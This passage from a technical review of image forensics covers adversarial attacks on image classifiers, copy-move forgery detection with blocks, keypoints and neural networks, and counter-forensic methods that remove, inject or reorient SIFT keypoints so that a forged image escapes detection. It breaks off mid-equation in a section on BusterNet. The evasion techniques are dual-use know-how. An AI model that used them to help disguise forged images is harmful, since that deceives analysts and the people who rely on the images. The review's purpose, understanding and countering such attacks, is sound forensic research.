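The two edits also differ in how much work they take. Rosenfeld and colleagues recorded what happened at each position without optimising anything. An attacker could try several positions and keep the most disruptive one. If each position independently had the 20.6% chance that they measured, at least one of five tries would disturb the other detections about 68% of the time. The true figure would be lower, since neighbouring positions tend to give similar results and some pictures are more vulnerable than others. Pixle needs tens or hundreds of queries for each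 image, and its result is specific to that image and model. Limiting queries, or returning a label without a probability, would make the attack much harder.

A cow copied within an image is an ordinary copy-move forgery, and it leaves a whole duplicated region for detection software to match. Pixle also copies from the same image, but it fits the definition only loosely because it scatters the pixels of each patch, leaving no duplicated region for a detector to find.

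### Stickers on traffic signs

Some papers also use "copy-paste" for attacks that copy from outside the image. Bi and Qu (2025), in *Copy-paste attacks*, made stickers from parts of one traffic sign, such as an arrow or the letters ST from a stop sign, and stuck them onto another. They drove a model car with a single camera past the signs. Four classifiers recognised between 70% and 94% of the clean signs, but between 27% and 60% of the altered ones. Bi and Qu also counted an attack as successful if the car wavered because no label had a probability above 0.5, so not every failure was a wrong turn.

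The stickers are closer to splicing than to copy-move forgery, which would require the arrow to come from a sign in the same photograph. Bi and Qu also altered the physical sign and did not edit the camera's file, so a forensic detector that classified the image as authentic would be correct.

### Training on pasted objects

One defence is to include edited pictures in the model's training data. Developers of object detectors have long pasted objects from one training image into another, just to make the data more varied. Nearly the same operation produced the image of the elephant in the living room.

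Gairola and colleagues tested whether copy-paste training reduces a detector's dependence on context. Without it, a detector called Co-DINO scored 6.3 points lower on generated scenes with unusual combinations of objects than on those with typical ones. Ordinary copy-paste training cut the gap to 3.9 points, and their own method, which favours unusual combinations when choosing what to paste, cut it to 2.1. On real photographs, which matter more, the gap shrank much less, from 9.2 points to 9.0 with ordinary copy-paste training and 8.5 with their method. Their method was also trained on other scenes from the generator that produced the test scenes, which may have helped it on those scenes.

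The fine-tuned DINOv3 classifier benefited more. Ordinary copy-paste training reduced its gap on real photographs from 5.5 points to 3.7, slightly better than the 4.0 it reached when the researchers also favored unusual partners. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the pasting itself.

Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained a YOLO detector with about 11,000 extra images in which they had moved, rotated or resized an object or replaced its background. On unedited test photographs, AP rose by 1.1% to 2.6%, depending on the type of edit, and missed objects fell by 8.9% to 21.1%. The retrained detectors also drew 22% to 36% more boxes, which by itself would reduce misses. Still, training on edited images did not make the detector worse on ordinary ones. Neither group measured whether a pasted object still changed the labels of the objects near it.

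### Adversarial training and guarantees

Adversarial training adds attacked images, with their correct labels, to the training data. Pomponi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2023), in *Rearranging Pixels Is a Powerful Black-Box Attack*, tried it against Pixle. Running Pixle on every training image would have taken too long, so they used a related white-box attack that uses the network's gradients to help choose pixels, and moved between 5% and 40% of an image's pixels in one step. On CIFAR-10, Pixle then succeeded as often as before, but it needed five times as many queries on average and changed more than three times as many pixels. This helps mainly if the classifier's owner limits queries or someone inspects the images. On a small set of infrared scenes, Pixle's success rate fell as well.

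Bi and Qu had less success with their stickers. When they replaced a quarter of the sign images in the training data with stickered signs, accuracy on stickered signs rose by one to six points, to a maximum of 66%, and accuracy on clean signs fell by two to four points. Training on stickered signs alone raised accuracy on stickered signs more, to between 55% and 70%, but the classifiers then recognised only 35% to 63% of clean signs.

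Attacks that change only a few pixels are especially hard to train against. When an attack can change every pixel by a limited amount, a defender can find damaging examples in a few steps, but finding the few pixels that do the most damage takes many more. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) compared two leading training methods with different numbers of steps, and the share of images that the models still classified correctly under attack ranged from zero to 61.7%.

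Some defences come with a proof that changing up to a given number of pixels cannot alter the label. Most of these take a vote among many classifiers, which requires a lot of computation. Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, proposed a simpler classifier with better guarantees, but they demonstrated it on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contain small grey images of digits and clothes. Protecting a detector that works on street scenes is a much harder problem.

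### Smoothing

Smoothing seems a natural defence against Pixle. A median filter, for example, replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. If a dark pixel with a value of 30 sits among eight lawn pixels with a value of 120, the median of the nine is 120, so the filter replaces the dark pixel with a lawn value. The same filter would remove little more than some fine texture from a pasted elephant.

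The evidence for smoothing comes from other attacks and is mixed. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), median filtering made almost no difference to ordinary classifiers. It worked well combined with adversarial training, but the attacks in that test were not adapted to the filter. *BlurNet* (2019) smoothed the features inside the network and worked against stickers on traffic signs. It failed against noise that could alter every pixel, because it relied on the disturbance being confined to part of the image.

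A median filter should remove Pixle's isolated pixels more effectively than it removes noise spread over the whole picture. But Pixle chooses its changes using the output of the complete system. If that system included the filter, the search would keep only changes that remained after filtering, such as several copied pixels that happened to land side by side. The filter would probably make Pixle need more queries and pixels, as adversarial training did.

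## Finding copied regions by matching blocks and keypoints

A duplicated region can have any shape, size and position, so searching an image for it directly would take far too long. Detectors instead compare many small parts of the image with each other and look for a group of matching parts that were all moved in the same way.

### Sorting blocks

The method Fridrich, Soukal and Lukáš published in 2003 divides the image into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels. Each block is offset from the next by one pixel, so neighbouring blocks overlap almost completely. Without the overlap, the blocks would divide the source and the copy in the same way only if the forger had moved the region by a multiple of 16 pixels.

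Comparing pixels directly fails if the file was compressed after the forgery, because JPEG compression changes the source and the copy slightly differently. The method instead applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which turns a block's 256 pixel values into 256 coefficients. Each coefficient measures the strength of one pattern, from the overall brightness to the finest stripes. The method then quantises the coefficients by dividing each by a step size and rounding. With a step of 10, coefficients of 41 and 43 both become 4, so a small difference disappears. With larger steps, the method can match copies after heavier compression, but it also matches more unrelated blocks. Rounding can also give true copies different values, since 44 becomes 4 and 46 becomes 5.

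A 512 × 512 image has 497 × 497 = 247,009 overlapping blocks. Comparing every block with every other would take

$$\frac{247{,}009 \times 247{,}008}{2} \approx 30.5 \text{ billion}$$

comparisons. To avoid this, the method writes each block's 256 rounded coefficients as a row and sorts the rows as a dictionary sorts words, by the first number, then by the second, and so on. Identical rows end up next to each other. Sorting $n$ rows takes about $n \log_2 n$ comparisons, here 4.4 million, and comparing each row with the next takes another 247,008. The total is about 6,500 times smaller than 30.5 billion.

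A single matching pair of blocks is weak evidence of copying, because two patches of clear sky can also match. The method therefore records each pair's shift vector, the horizontal and vertical distance from one block to the other, and counts how often each shift occurs. Suppose a forger copies a 64 × 64 region 200 pixels to the right and 120 pixels down. The region contains 49 × 49 = 2,401 complete blocks, and each has an exact copy at the shift (200, 120). Accidental matches usually have many different shifts, so few share the same one. If the count for a shift exceeds a threshold, the method marks all the blocks matched at that shift.

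The threshold limits how small a copy the method can find. When Christlein and colleagues tested these DCT features in their 2012 evaluation, they required 1,000 matching pairs. An exact square copy would have to be at least 47 pixels wide to produce that many. They also ignored pairs less than 50 pixels apart, because nearby parts of a photograph often look alike.

In practice, the search misses some of the 2,401 pairs. Rounding separates some matching blocks, and in a repetitive texture a third block may sort between the two blocks of a pair. Checking several nearby rows instead of only the next one recovers some of these pairs.

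Rotation is a more serious problem. If the forger rotated the 64 × 64 copy by 10 degrees, blocks on opposite sides of it would have moved by different amounts. Even if every block still matched its original, the 2,401 pairs would be spread over roughly 80 shifts, with about 30 pairs each. Most blocks wouldn't match anyway, because rotation also changes their DCT coefficients.

### Matching keypoints

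*A SIFT-based forensic method for copy-move attack detection and transformation recovery* (Amerini, Ballan and colleagues, 2011) describes a detector for rotated and resized copies. It uses the scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT), which computer vision researchers had developed to match objects across photographs. SIFT describes only the distinctive points in an image, such as corners and spots.

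To find these keypoints, SIFT blurs the image by increasing amounts and subtracts each version from the next. A point becomes a keypoint if its value in these differences is either higher than at all neighbouring positions and blur levels or lower than at all of them. The blur level gives the keypoint's scale. SIFT also assigns the keypoint an orientation, the main direction in which brightness changes around it.

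SIFT computes the descriptor from a 16 × 16 area around the keypoint, aligned with the keypoint's orientation and sampled at its scale. It divides the area into a 4 × 4 grid and measures how strongly brightness changes in each of eight directions within each cell, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. If a forger rotates a copied window frame by 30 degrees and enlarges it, the area turns and grows with the frame, so the 128 numbers stay nearly the same.

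The detector then looks for keypoints with similar descriptors, usually with a ratio test. The test divides the distance to the nearest descriptor by the distance to the second nearest and accepts the match if the result is below about 0.6. A fixed distance limit works badly because some descriptors are much more distinctive than others. Distances of 40 and 200 give a ratio of 0.2, so the nearest descriptor is probably a copy, while distances of 180 and 200 give 0.9, so the nearest is probably the closest of many unrelated points.

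This test has trouble with regions pasted several times, because the second-nearest descriptor may also be a copy. Amerini and colleagues therefore continued down the list of distances as long as each was less than half the next. With distances of 10, 30, 200 and 210, their version accepts the first two matches, while the ordinary test accepts only the first. On ten photographs with repeated copies, their version found almost three times as many matches on average. For two copies of a gun in one picture, it found 54 matches instead of 2. It still appears to miss copies whose descriptors are almost equally close, because the ratio of the first two distances is then near 1.

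Next, the detector groups the matched keypoints by their position in the image. It starts with each point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until the next merge would join points that are too far apart. It reports a forgery if at least three matched pairs link one cluster to another. The results depend heavily on when the merging stops. In one test, raising the stopping threshold from 2.2 to 3 reduced the share of forgeries found from 100% to 62%, and false alarms from about 8% to 4%.

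Once the detector has classified an image as forged, it estimates what the forger did to the copy. It assumes that every point $(x, y)$ in one area moved to a point $(x', y')$ in the other according to

$$\begin{pmatrix} x' \\ y' \end{pmatrix} = A \begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix} + t,$$

where the 2 × 2 matrix $A$ contains the rotation and resizing, and $t$ is the shift. There are six unknowns and each matched pair gives two equations, so three pairs are enough. But a single wrong match among the three would ruin the estimate. The detector therefore uses a procedure called RANSAC, which picks three pairs at random, calculates $A$ and $t$, and counts how many of the other pairs agree. It does this 1,000 times and keeps the answer with the most agreement. Even if only one match in five were correct, at least one of the 1,000 picks would almost certainly contain three correct ones.

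The estimates can be very accurate. In a picture of cars, the researchers rotated the copy by 20 degrees and stretched it by factors of 1.4 and 1.2, and the detector estimated 20.07 degrees, 1.404 and 1.198. On a larger and harder set of images, the average error was only 1.55 degrees for rotation, but 0.27 and 0.20 for the stretching factors. Amerini and colleagues call these errors small, but the stretching errors don't seem small when the true factors ranged from 0.5 to 2.

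The larger set had 700 forgeries and 1,300 originals, and the detector found 93% of the forgeries while wrongly flagging 12% of the originals. It had the most trouble with copies doubled in size and with those rotated by 40 degrees and stretched unevenly. The forgeries were random rectangles pasted at random, so they may not represent the regions a forger would choose.

Amerini and colleagues also compared their SIFT detector with their own version of the 2003 block method on 220 smaller images. The SIFT detector found all the forgeries and flagged 8% of the originals, while the block method found 89% and flagged 84%. They attribute the block method's false alarms to its inability to handle rotated and resized copies. That could explain missed forgeries but not false alarms on originals, which contain no copies. Their settings probably contributed, because Christlein and colleagues had far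 fewer false alarms with DCT features.

### Blocks and keypoints compared

Christlein and colleagues evaluated fifteen methods. Thirteen describe blocks, and the other two, SIFT and the related SURF, describe keypoints. The table compares four of the fifteen on exact copies. Zernike moments, explained below, describe a block in a way that barely changes when the block is rotated.

| Features | Forgeries found (of 48) | Originals flagged (of 48) | Pixel F1 | Mean time per image | Minimum memory |
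|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCT blocks | 48 | 13 | 85.0% | 9.9 hours | 9,857 MB |
| Zernike blocks | 48 | 4 | 90.3% | 2.0 hours | 462 MB |
| SIFT keypoints | 38 | 5 | 63.1% | 10 minutes | 17 MB |
| SURF keypoints | 43 | 4 | 69.5% | 18 minutes | 20 MB |

These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers tuned the thresholds on the same collection of images. The times are for unoptimised software and images of about 3000 × 2300 pixels. On images of at most 800 × 600 pixels, Amerini and colleagues needed about 5 seconds for SIFT and 295 seconds for DCT blocks.

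The keypoint methods missed forgeries mainly where the copied region had little detail. One test picture contained a copied kitten whose body was covered in almost uniform fur, with few corners or spots for SIFT to describe. Blocks cover the fur as densely as the rest of the picture, and the best block methods often did better than SIFT and SURF on smooth regions. On rough surfaces such as rocks, the keypoint methods were among the best. A forger can also defeat a detector that depends on keypoints by removing them, which prevents the match.

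Small copies caused a similar problem. When Christlein and colleagues pasted a random 64 × 64 block five times into each image, SIFT's pixel F1 score was only 10%, even with the matching rule for multiple copies. Zernike blocks scored 70% with that rule but only 34% without it. The test combined small size with repeated pasting, but the researchers attributed SIFT's failure mainly to the lack of keypoints in such small blocks. In another image, someone had copied three ship passengers onto the sea and saved the file at JPEG quality 70. SURF found one of them. Zernike blocks found all three but also marked parts of the sky.

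Keypoints handled large changes to the copy much better than blocks did. Several block features worked when the copy was up to 9% larger or smaller than the source, but beyond that only SIFT and SURF marked the copied pixels acceptably. Zernike blocks handled rotation well, while most other block features did not. SIFT and SURF also did best in the hardest combined test, which rotated the copy by 60 degrees, enlarged it by 40% and saved the image at JPEG quality 50.

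JPEG compression alone had a limited effect on keypoint matching. Amerini and colleagues' detector found 93% of forgeries at quality 50 and 87% at quality 20, with little change in false alarms. In the 2012 evaluation, several block methods, including DCT and Zernike, also found at least 90% of forgeries at every quality level, but the precision of block methods gradually fell towards 50%. In a test with equal numbers of forgeries and originals, a program that flagged every image would have 50% precision and find every forgery, so finding 90% of forgeries at that precision is little evidence that a method can distinguish them from originals.

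Shrinking an image before the search saves time, but it made all the methods considerably worse. Christlein and colleagues instead recommend searching large collections with keypoints and then examining suspicious images at full size with Zernike blocks. The keypoint search could still miss a forgery with a smooth copied region, in which case the image would not get the full-size examination.

### Dense matching with PatchMatch

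In the 2012 evaluation, matching took up about 70% of the total running time for Zernike blocks. Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2015), in *Efficient Dense-Field Copy–Move Forgery Detection*, sped up this step by replacing the usual search with PatchMatch, an algorithm originally developed for image editing. Their method is still dense, meaning that it uses a descriptor for nearly every pixel. They report that their detector was at least as accurate as earlier dense methods, generally more robust and typically much faster.

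A Zernike moment measures how well a circular patch fits a particular wave-like pattern. Its value is a complex number, and rotating the patch changes the number's angle but not its magnitude. The detector uses only the magnitude, so a rotated copy has nearly the same descriptor as its source.

PatchMatch starts by pairing each pixel with another pixel at random. Most of these pairs are bad matches, but in an image with hundreds of thousands of pixels, a few are close to correct. The algorithm then spreads good matches to neighbouring pixels. If the pixel at (100, 100) matches the one at (300, 220), it tests whether (101, 100) matches (301, 220). It also tests random positions at various distances from each pixel's current match, in case one is better. It repeats these steps a few times.

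In a rotated or resized copy, the shift between a pixel and its match changes gradually from pixel to pixel. Cozzolino and colleagues therefore added guesses that continue the trend. If the last two pixels had horizontal shifts of 196 and 198, one guess for the next pixel is 200.

Ehret (2018), in *Automatic Detection of Internal Copy-Move Forgeries in Images*, re-implemented the method and described how it uses these matches to detect forgeries. Every pixel has a best match, even in an authentic image, so the detector tests whether the matches in a small disc around each pixel fit a single combination of shift, rotation and stretching. It keeps pixels where the fit is good, then discards regions smaller than 1,200 pixels and matches less than 50 pixels apart.

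In Ehret's examples, this method worked on a plain copy, a copy rotated by 10 degrees and an image with moderate added noise. It failed on a copy blended into its surroundings by Poisson editing, which adjusts the pasted colours so that no visible edge remains. Replacing the Zernike moments with SIFT descriptors computed at every pixel fixed this but produced more false alarms, including on an untouched image. Several copies of one object also caused problems, because neighbouring pixels could match different copies and therefore have different shifts.

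### Repeated windows and tiles

The main cause of false alarms is genuine repetition. Two windows of the same design have similar corners, so their descriptors match, and the matches have nearly the same shift because the windows have the same shape. In one picture from the 2012 evaluation, someone had copied two stone heads on a highly symmetrical building. SURF found the heads but also marked large parts of the untouched building, whereas Zernike blocks marked the heads correctly.

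Geometric checks remove many accidental matches. A leaf in one corner may resemble a leaf in another, but the leaves around them are unlikely to match with the same shift and rotation. Ehret's Zernike version did not flag an untouched photograph containing several similar objects.

Regular architecture is harder because it passes the same checks. If ten identical windows stand in a row, 120 pixels apart, each of the nine neighbouring pairs can produce matches with the shift (120, 0), so the façade may have more agreeing matches than a single copied window would. Requiring more matches or a larger matching area wouldn't solve this and would make the detector miss small forgeries. Networks trained to find copied regions have the same problem.

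A stricter comparison can help, since two real windows are almost never identical pixel for pixel. They reflect different parts of the street, the camera sees them from slightly different angles, and the sensor adds different noise to each. An exact copy repeats these details. Cozzolino, Gragnaniello and Verdoliva (2013), in *Image forgery detection based on the fusion of machine learning and block-matching*, used this difference in an earlier PatchMatch detector, which assumed that the copy had been shifted but otherwise changed little. It flagged only 5 of 1,050 authentic images and 271 of 450 forgeries. Most of the forgeries it missed were splices, which a search for duplicates is not expected to find.

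However, rotation, resizing and compression also change the fine details of a copied region. A detector that tolerates those changes must also tolerate some of the differences between two genuine windows. Cozzolino and colleagues give the example of a close-up of a tree, where it may be very hard to tell whether one leaf is a rotated and resized copy of another.

Clear sky and overexposed areas are an extreme case, because their blocks can be identical without any copying. The 2013 detector discarded matches in perfectly flat areas, which prevented those false alarms but also meant it couldn't detect a flat patch of white sky pasted over a bird.

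When a detector marks two windows as a match, an analyst can use the estimated shift, rotation and scale to lay one over the other and compare their reflections and scratches. Christlein and colleagues also suggest testing for traces of resizing or repeated JPEG compression, which a row of real windows wouldn't produce by itself. Heavy compression of the photograph may remove both the small details and those traces.

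## Removing keypoints to defeat matching, and detecting the removal

SIFT can often match a copied region that the forger has rotated, resized or compressed, but only if it finds keypoints there. A forger who expects a SIFT search can try to delete the keypoints without visibly changing the picture. Much of the research on this comes from one group in Florence and Siena. Its members attacked a copy-move detector that two of them had helped to design, and then built detectors for the attacks.

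### Deleting one keypoint from each pair

SIFT discards many candidate keypoints as unstable, either because the surrounding area has too little contrast or because the point lies too close to an edge. In *Counter-forensics of SIFT-based copy-move detection by means of keypoint classification*, Amerini, Barni and colleagues (2013) call these two limits the main weakness of SIFT. If a keypoint on a copied window only just exceeds the contrast limit, changing nearby pixels by a few grey levels makes SIFT reject it. A viewer probably won't notice the change, but the detector no longer has a descriptor to match for that point.

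Each match needs two keypoints, so deleting either one breaks it. If a copied window has 40 matched pairs, the forger can break 20 by deleting their keypoints in the source region and the other 20 by deleting their keypoints in the target. Each region then keeps half of its matched keypoints, so neither looks empty when an analyst plots them.

The forger doesn't have to break every match. The group attacked the 2011 SIFT detector, which was set to report a forgery only if at least four matched pairs linked two areas, so three surviving pairs would not expose the copy.

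### Three kinds of keypoint

Earlier attacks made the same kind of change at every keypoint, often with visible results. For example, warping the pixels around a keypoint on the edge of a building may delete the keypoint, but it also bends the edge. A light blur might delete the keypoint less visibly.

Amerini and colleagues instead sorted keypoints by the histogram of the area around each one, a count of the pixels at each brightness. A histogram with one peak usually means a nearly uniform area, such as water. Two peaks suggest an edge or a simple shape, such as the top of a building, and three or more suggest a busy texture, such as leaves.

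Their attack first lightly blurs the area around every keypoint, which deletes the weakest ones with little loss of image quality. In uniform and busy areas, it then replaces the area around each remaining keypoint with a similar patch from another photograph that contains no keypoints. These patches are matched by brightness alone, not shape, and would break up a straight edge, so for keypoints on edges the attack uses an earlier method that makes the smallest pixel change needed to lower the contrast below SIFT's limit. Deleting one keypoint can create another nearby, so the attack repeats for up to 40 rounds.

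The researchers measured the damage to the picture by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB). For brightness values from 0 to 255,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}\right),$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the original and altered pixels. A higher PSNR means less change, and an extra 10 dB means that the mean squared error is ten times smaller. On a picture of a dog, the new attack removed 98% of the keypoints at 37.8 dB, averaged over the altered patches. The earlier method, used on every keypoint, removed 94% at 25.6 dB. These values correspond to typical errors of about 3 and 13 grey levels. PSNR doesn't directly measure what people notice, but in this case the earlier method also left visible dots.

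The table compares the attacks on 1,338 ordinary photographs and on ten copy-move forgeries, which had between 23 and 150 matches each.

| Attack | Photographs with over 90% of keypoints removed | Patch PSNR at about 90% removal | Matches removed from forgeries | Forgeries left with fewer than four matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by class | 1,149 | 36.4 dB | 100% | 10 |
| Patch replacement only | 468 | 29.7 dB | 95.0% | 8 |
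| Smallest contrast change only | 147 | 28.0 dB | 80.3% | 2 |
| Light blur only | 12 | 40.6 dB | 63.1% | 0 |

Blurring did the least damage but left too many keypoints. Sorting gave the best compromise, although it removed every keypoint from only 32 of the 1,338 photographs. On the forgeries, it beat patch replacement mainly in picture quality, with an average PSNR of 43.4 dB against 32.2 dB. Amerini and colleagues count one forgery as still exposed when patch replacement had left a single match, although the detector should have missed it by the rule of four pairs.

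Programs implement SIFT slightly differently, and the attack was much less effective against one it wasn't designed for. It used VLFeat, a common library, to find the keypoints to remove. It removed 91.8% of the keypoints that VLFeat detected and 75% to 80% of those that two other programs detected, but only 9.5% of those that a fourth, Rob Hess's library, detected. Hess's library often places keypoints elsewhere, so the attack didn't alter the areas around them. On 216 photographs, Hess's library found more keypoints after the attack than before.

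This gives the analyst an easy defence, but it depends on the forger not knowing which program the analyst uses. When the attack targeted keypoints from both VLFeat and Hess's library, it removed 76.7% of Hess's and still removed 91.5% of VLFeat's. The researchers compared the damage in only one picture, where patch PSNR fell slightly, from 37.75 to 36.56 dB.

### Textured areas without keypoints

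Removing keypoints also leaves evidence. A stone façade normally has many keypoints, so an analyst who finds almost none there has reason to suspect an attack, although their absence from a clear sky would be unremarkable. Amerini and colleagues raised this problem themselves, and noted that the loss is less obvious if the forger divides the deletions between the original region and its copy.

In *Removal and injection of keypoints for SIFT-based copy-move counter-forensics* (2013), Amerini, Barni and colleagues responded with keypoint injection, which adds new keypoints after deleting the old ones. They reasoned that if blurring deletes keypoints by reducing detail, increasing local contrast should create some. The new keypoints need descriptors unlike those of the originals, or they would restore the matches. The procedure therefore compares the result with the original picture and undoes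 most injections that match.

The researchers compared five ways of injecting keypoints. Average injection rates ranged from 11% to 27.9%, so the treated pictures still had far fewer keypoints than before. The highest rate came from a stronger blur, which can create keypoints even though a light blur deletes them.

In one picture of a building under clouds, the number of keypoints fell from 73 to 0 after removal and rose to 35 after injection. The clouds still had none, as expected in an almost flat area. SIFT found 12 matches between the treated picture and the original, but only one linked the same place in both. The other 11 were false matches, which can help a forger by misleading an analyst. The injection also lowered the PSNR of the whole picture by 2.5 dB, since it was a second round of editing.

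Two copy-move examples show that a forger may have little margin for avoiding detection. In the first, someone copied a church window onto the central façade. Removal eliminated the matches but visibly thinned out the keypoints in the copy, and injection put back only three keypoints. In the second, a copied statue still had two matches after removal and three after injection. A detector that required three matches instead of four would have reported the statue, though it would probably also raise more false alarms.

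### Detecting the removal

Analysts could detect keypoint removal only by eye until Costanzo, Amerini and colleagues (2014) automated the search with three detectors in *Forensic Analysis of SIFT Keypoint Removal and Injection*. The detectors look for textured areas where keypoints are absent or abnormally distributed, whether the forger has treated the whole image or only part of it.

The researchers tested the detectors against the leading removal attacks and then against an injection attack of their own. They also made copy-move forgeries that evaded SIFT-based detectors and reported that the new detectors exposed them. A later paper by three of the four researchers describes the detectors as robust to injection, but this is not independent confirmation.

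The paper's public abstract gives no error rates, and false alarms could be a serious problem. Noise reduction, a soft lens or heavy compression can also weaken the contrast that SIFT keypoints depend on, so an analyst would need to know how often the detectors flag genuine photographs affected in these ways.

Missing keypoints are also weaker evidence than a match. A patch of wall with unnaturally few keypoints suggests that someone altered it, but doesn't show where the new content came from, as a match would. An analyst could still use it to decide where to look more closely, for example by comparing that patch with the rest of the picture block by block.

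### Keeping the keypoints but breaking the matches

The next attack, in *SIFT Match Removal and Keypoint Preservation Through Dominant Orientation Shift* (Caldelli, Amerini and Costanzo, 2015), was meant to avoid leaving areas without keypoints. It left a keypoint in place but changed the direction SIFT assigns to it.

SIFT assigns each keypoint a direction by sorting the brightness changes around it into 36 bins of 10 degrees each and choosing the fullest bin. The descriptor is aligned with that direction, so a shift of 10 degrees at one of two matching keypoints changes many of the descriptor's 128 numbers, even though the two areas still look much alike.

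To cause the shift, the attack replaces the area around one keypoint of each pair with a similar patch whose own keypoint points in a slightly different direction. Finding a suitable patch takes a large collection, so the researchers extracted more than 555,000 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and about twice as many of 8 × 8 from 750 other photographs.

They tested the attack on ten copy-move forgeries with 290 matches in total. The larger patches left 81.9% of the matched keypoints but only 16 matches (5.52%), with an average patch PSNR of 36.76 dB. The smaller patches left 50 matches. Under the rule of four pairs, the larger patches would have hidden eight of the ten forgeries and the smaller ones six. In two pictures, six matches survived even the larger patches.

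The attack therefore makes the number of keypoints look more natural, but some matches survive. Caldelli and colleagues did not run the 2014 detectors on the altered pictures, so their results do not show that those detectors would miss the alterations. The replacement patches could also leave traces, because each comes from another photograph and its noise and compression may differ from those of its surroundings. Blending and the small size of the patches would make these differences hard to measure.

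Cheng, Li and Zhou (2015) treated removal as an optimisation problem. Their paper, *Sift keypoint removal via convex relaxation*, reported that they could remove keypoints without seriously distorting the image. Convex relaxation replaces a hard optimisation problem with an easier one whose solution is close enough to be useful. *SIFT Keypoint Removal and Injection via Convex Relaxation* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) extended the approach to injecting keypoints.

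### Using block and keypoint detectors together

All these attacks exploit the way SIFT selects or describes keypoints. A block detector compares blocks across the whole image, so an analyst who uses both block and keypoint detectors might catch a forger who has prepared for only one.

Amerini and colleagues tried this on a single forgery, in which copied sand hid a person, using the 2003 DCT block method and the 2011 SIFT detector. They attacked the block method with an existing technique that crops the picture slightly, compresses it twice and resizes it to its original dimensions. Resizing recalculates the pixels from slightly different positions in the source and the copy, so their blocks match less closely.

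| Attack on the forgery | Block detector | SIFT detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | Found the copy | Found the copy |
| Cropping, compression and resizing | Missed it | Found the copy |
| Keypoint removal | Found the copy | Missed it |
| Both, in either order | Missed it | Missed it |

The second detector made the forger's work slightly harder, because neither attack was enough by itself. The forger had to anticipate both detectors and accept further loss of quality, but cropping, compressing and resizing a picture takes seconds in ordinary software, and the two attacks didn't interfere with each other. Resizing and repeated compression also leave traces, but so does uploading a genuine photograph to a social network. The combination was tried on only one picture, so the result doesn't show how often it would succeed.

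A newer dense detector would probably be harder to fool than the 2003 block method, though Amerini and colleagues did not test one. Keypoint removal changes only small patches of the image. A dense detector computes a descriptor for nearly every pixel instead of relying on keypoints, so it could still match most of the copied sand. If it used Zernike moments, it should also tolerate some resizing and recompression.

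Keypoint removal also defeats the two-step search that Christlein and colleagues recommended. The keypoint search runs first and finds no copied region, so the analyst never runs the block-based search with Zernike moments.

Running both on every picture avoids this problem but takes longer and causes more false alarms. In their evaluation, SIFT falsely flagged 5 of the 48 originals and Zernike blocks falsely flagged 4. An analyst who treated a flag from either as suspicious would have flagged between 5 and 9 originals (10% to 19%), depending on how many the two had in common.

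### Later detectors and learned keypoints

Some later detectors still use SIFT but accept far more keypoints. *Shrinking the Semantic Gap* (2022) drops the contrast limit and enlarges the image before searching it. *Image Copy-Move Forgery Detection and Localization Scheme* (2024) also collects excess keypoints. Both methods do this to cover smooth and small copied regions.

These changes might also make removal harder. Lowering a keypoint's contrast to just below the usual limit wouldn't remove it if the detector has no such limit. But replacing the patch around the keypoint could still break the match, because the descriptor would be computed from different pixels. The orientation attack wouldn't depend on the contrast limit.

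Other detectors use keypoints that a neural network has learned to find. *SuperPoint* (2017) presents a network that finds keypoints and computes their descriptors together. The network was about as good as SIFT at estimating the change in viewpoint between two photographs of one scene, and it tended to produce more correct matches. It could fail when one photograph was rotated far beyond anything in its training data, which is a drawback for finding rotated copies.

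*Two-Stage Copy-Move Forgery Detection with Self Deep Matching and Proposal SuperGlue* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2020) describes a copy-move detector that uses SuperPoint. One network first marks areas that look alike. SuperPoint then finds keypoints in the most suspicious areas, and another network, SuperGlue, matches them to remove false alarms and fill in missing parts. In their own test images, the researchers rotated, resized, stretched, brightened or darkened the copies. These changes test how well the detector copes with ordinary editing, not with keypoint removal, which is a deliberate attack on the matching.

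An attack designed for SIFT might not work on SuperPoint, a neural network that doesn't use SIFT's contrast and edge limits. An attacker with a copy of the network could instead use its gradients to find pixel changes that mislead it. Pao, Lai and Lin (2024) did something similar with visible patches in *Adversarial Patch for 3D Local Feature Extractor*. They placed two in a scene so that SuperPoint would match the first, seen from one viewpoint, with the second, seen from another.

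The researchers measured how often matching put the corners of an image within five pixels of their correct positions. Without patches, the figure for SuperPoint was 60%. Two patches 128 pixels wide with a chessboard pattern reduced it to 44%, and a pattern optimised against SuperPoint reduced it to 38%. Each pattern reduced SIFT's figure only from 66% to 59%. Chessboard patches 64 pixels wide had almost no effect on SuperPoint, so the attack needed large, conspicuous patches, which would be little help to a forger trying to hide a copy.

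Pao and colleagues compare their attack to copy-move forgery because it places matching patterns in one scene, but they leave forensic defences to future work. *A survey on Kornia* (2020) demonstrates a related attack on SIFT descriptors. The attack altered two unrelated pictures until they had matches that passed a geometric check. If this also worked within a single picture, an attacker might make a genuine photograph look like a copy-move forgery.

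No published work appears to test keypoint removal, injection or orientation shifting against copy-move detectors that use learned keypoints, or against those that use no keypoints. *Spectral Forensics of Diffusion Attention Graphs for Copy-Move Forgery Detection* describes a detector of the second kind, which searches for duplication in the attention patterns of an image generator. Deleting SIFT keypoints might barely affect such a detector, but an attacker who knew about it would probably choose a different attack.

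## Neural networks trained to find copied regions

Block and keypoint detectors depend on hand-designed descriptors and hand-tuned thresholds. A neural network can learn both from examples of forged images. In *BusterNet* (2018), Wu, Abd-Almageed and Natarajan described an early network of this kind. To their knowledge, it was the first copy-move detector to label which matching region was the source and which was the target.

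### Two branches and a fusion stage

BusterNet starts with the early layers of VGG16, a standard image classifier. These turn an image of 256 × 256 pixels into a 16 × 16 grid of locations, with 512 numbers for each location. The similarity branch compares every location with every other. It rescales the 512 numbers at each location to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then calculates the correlation between locations $i$ and $j$:

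$$\rho(i,j) = \frac{1}{512}\sum_{k=1}^{512} f_{i,k}\, f_{j,k}$$

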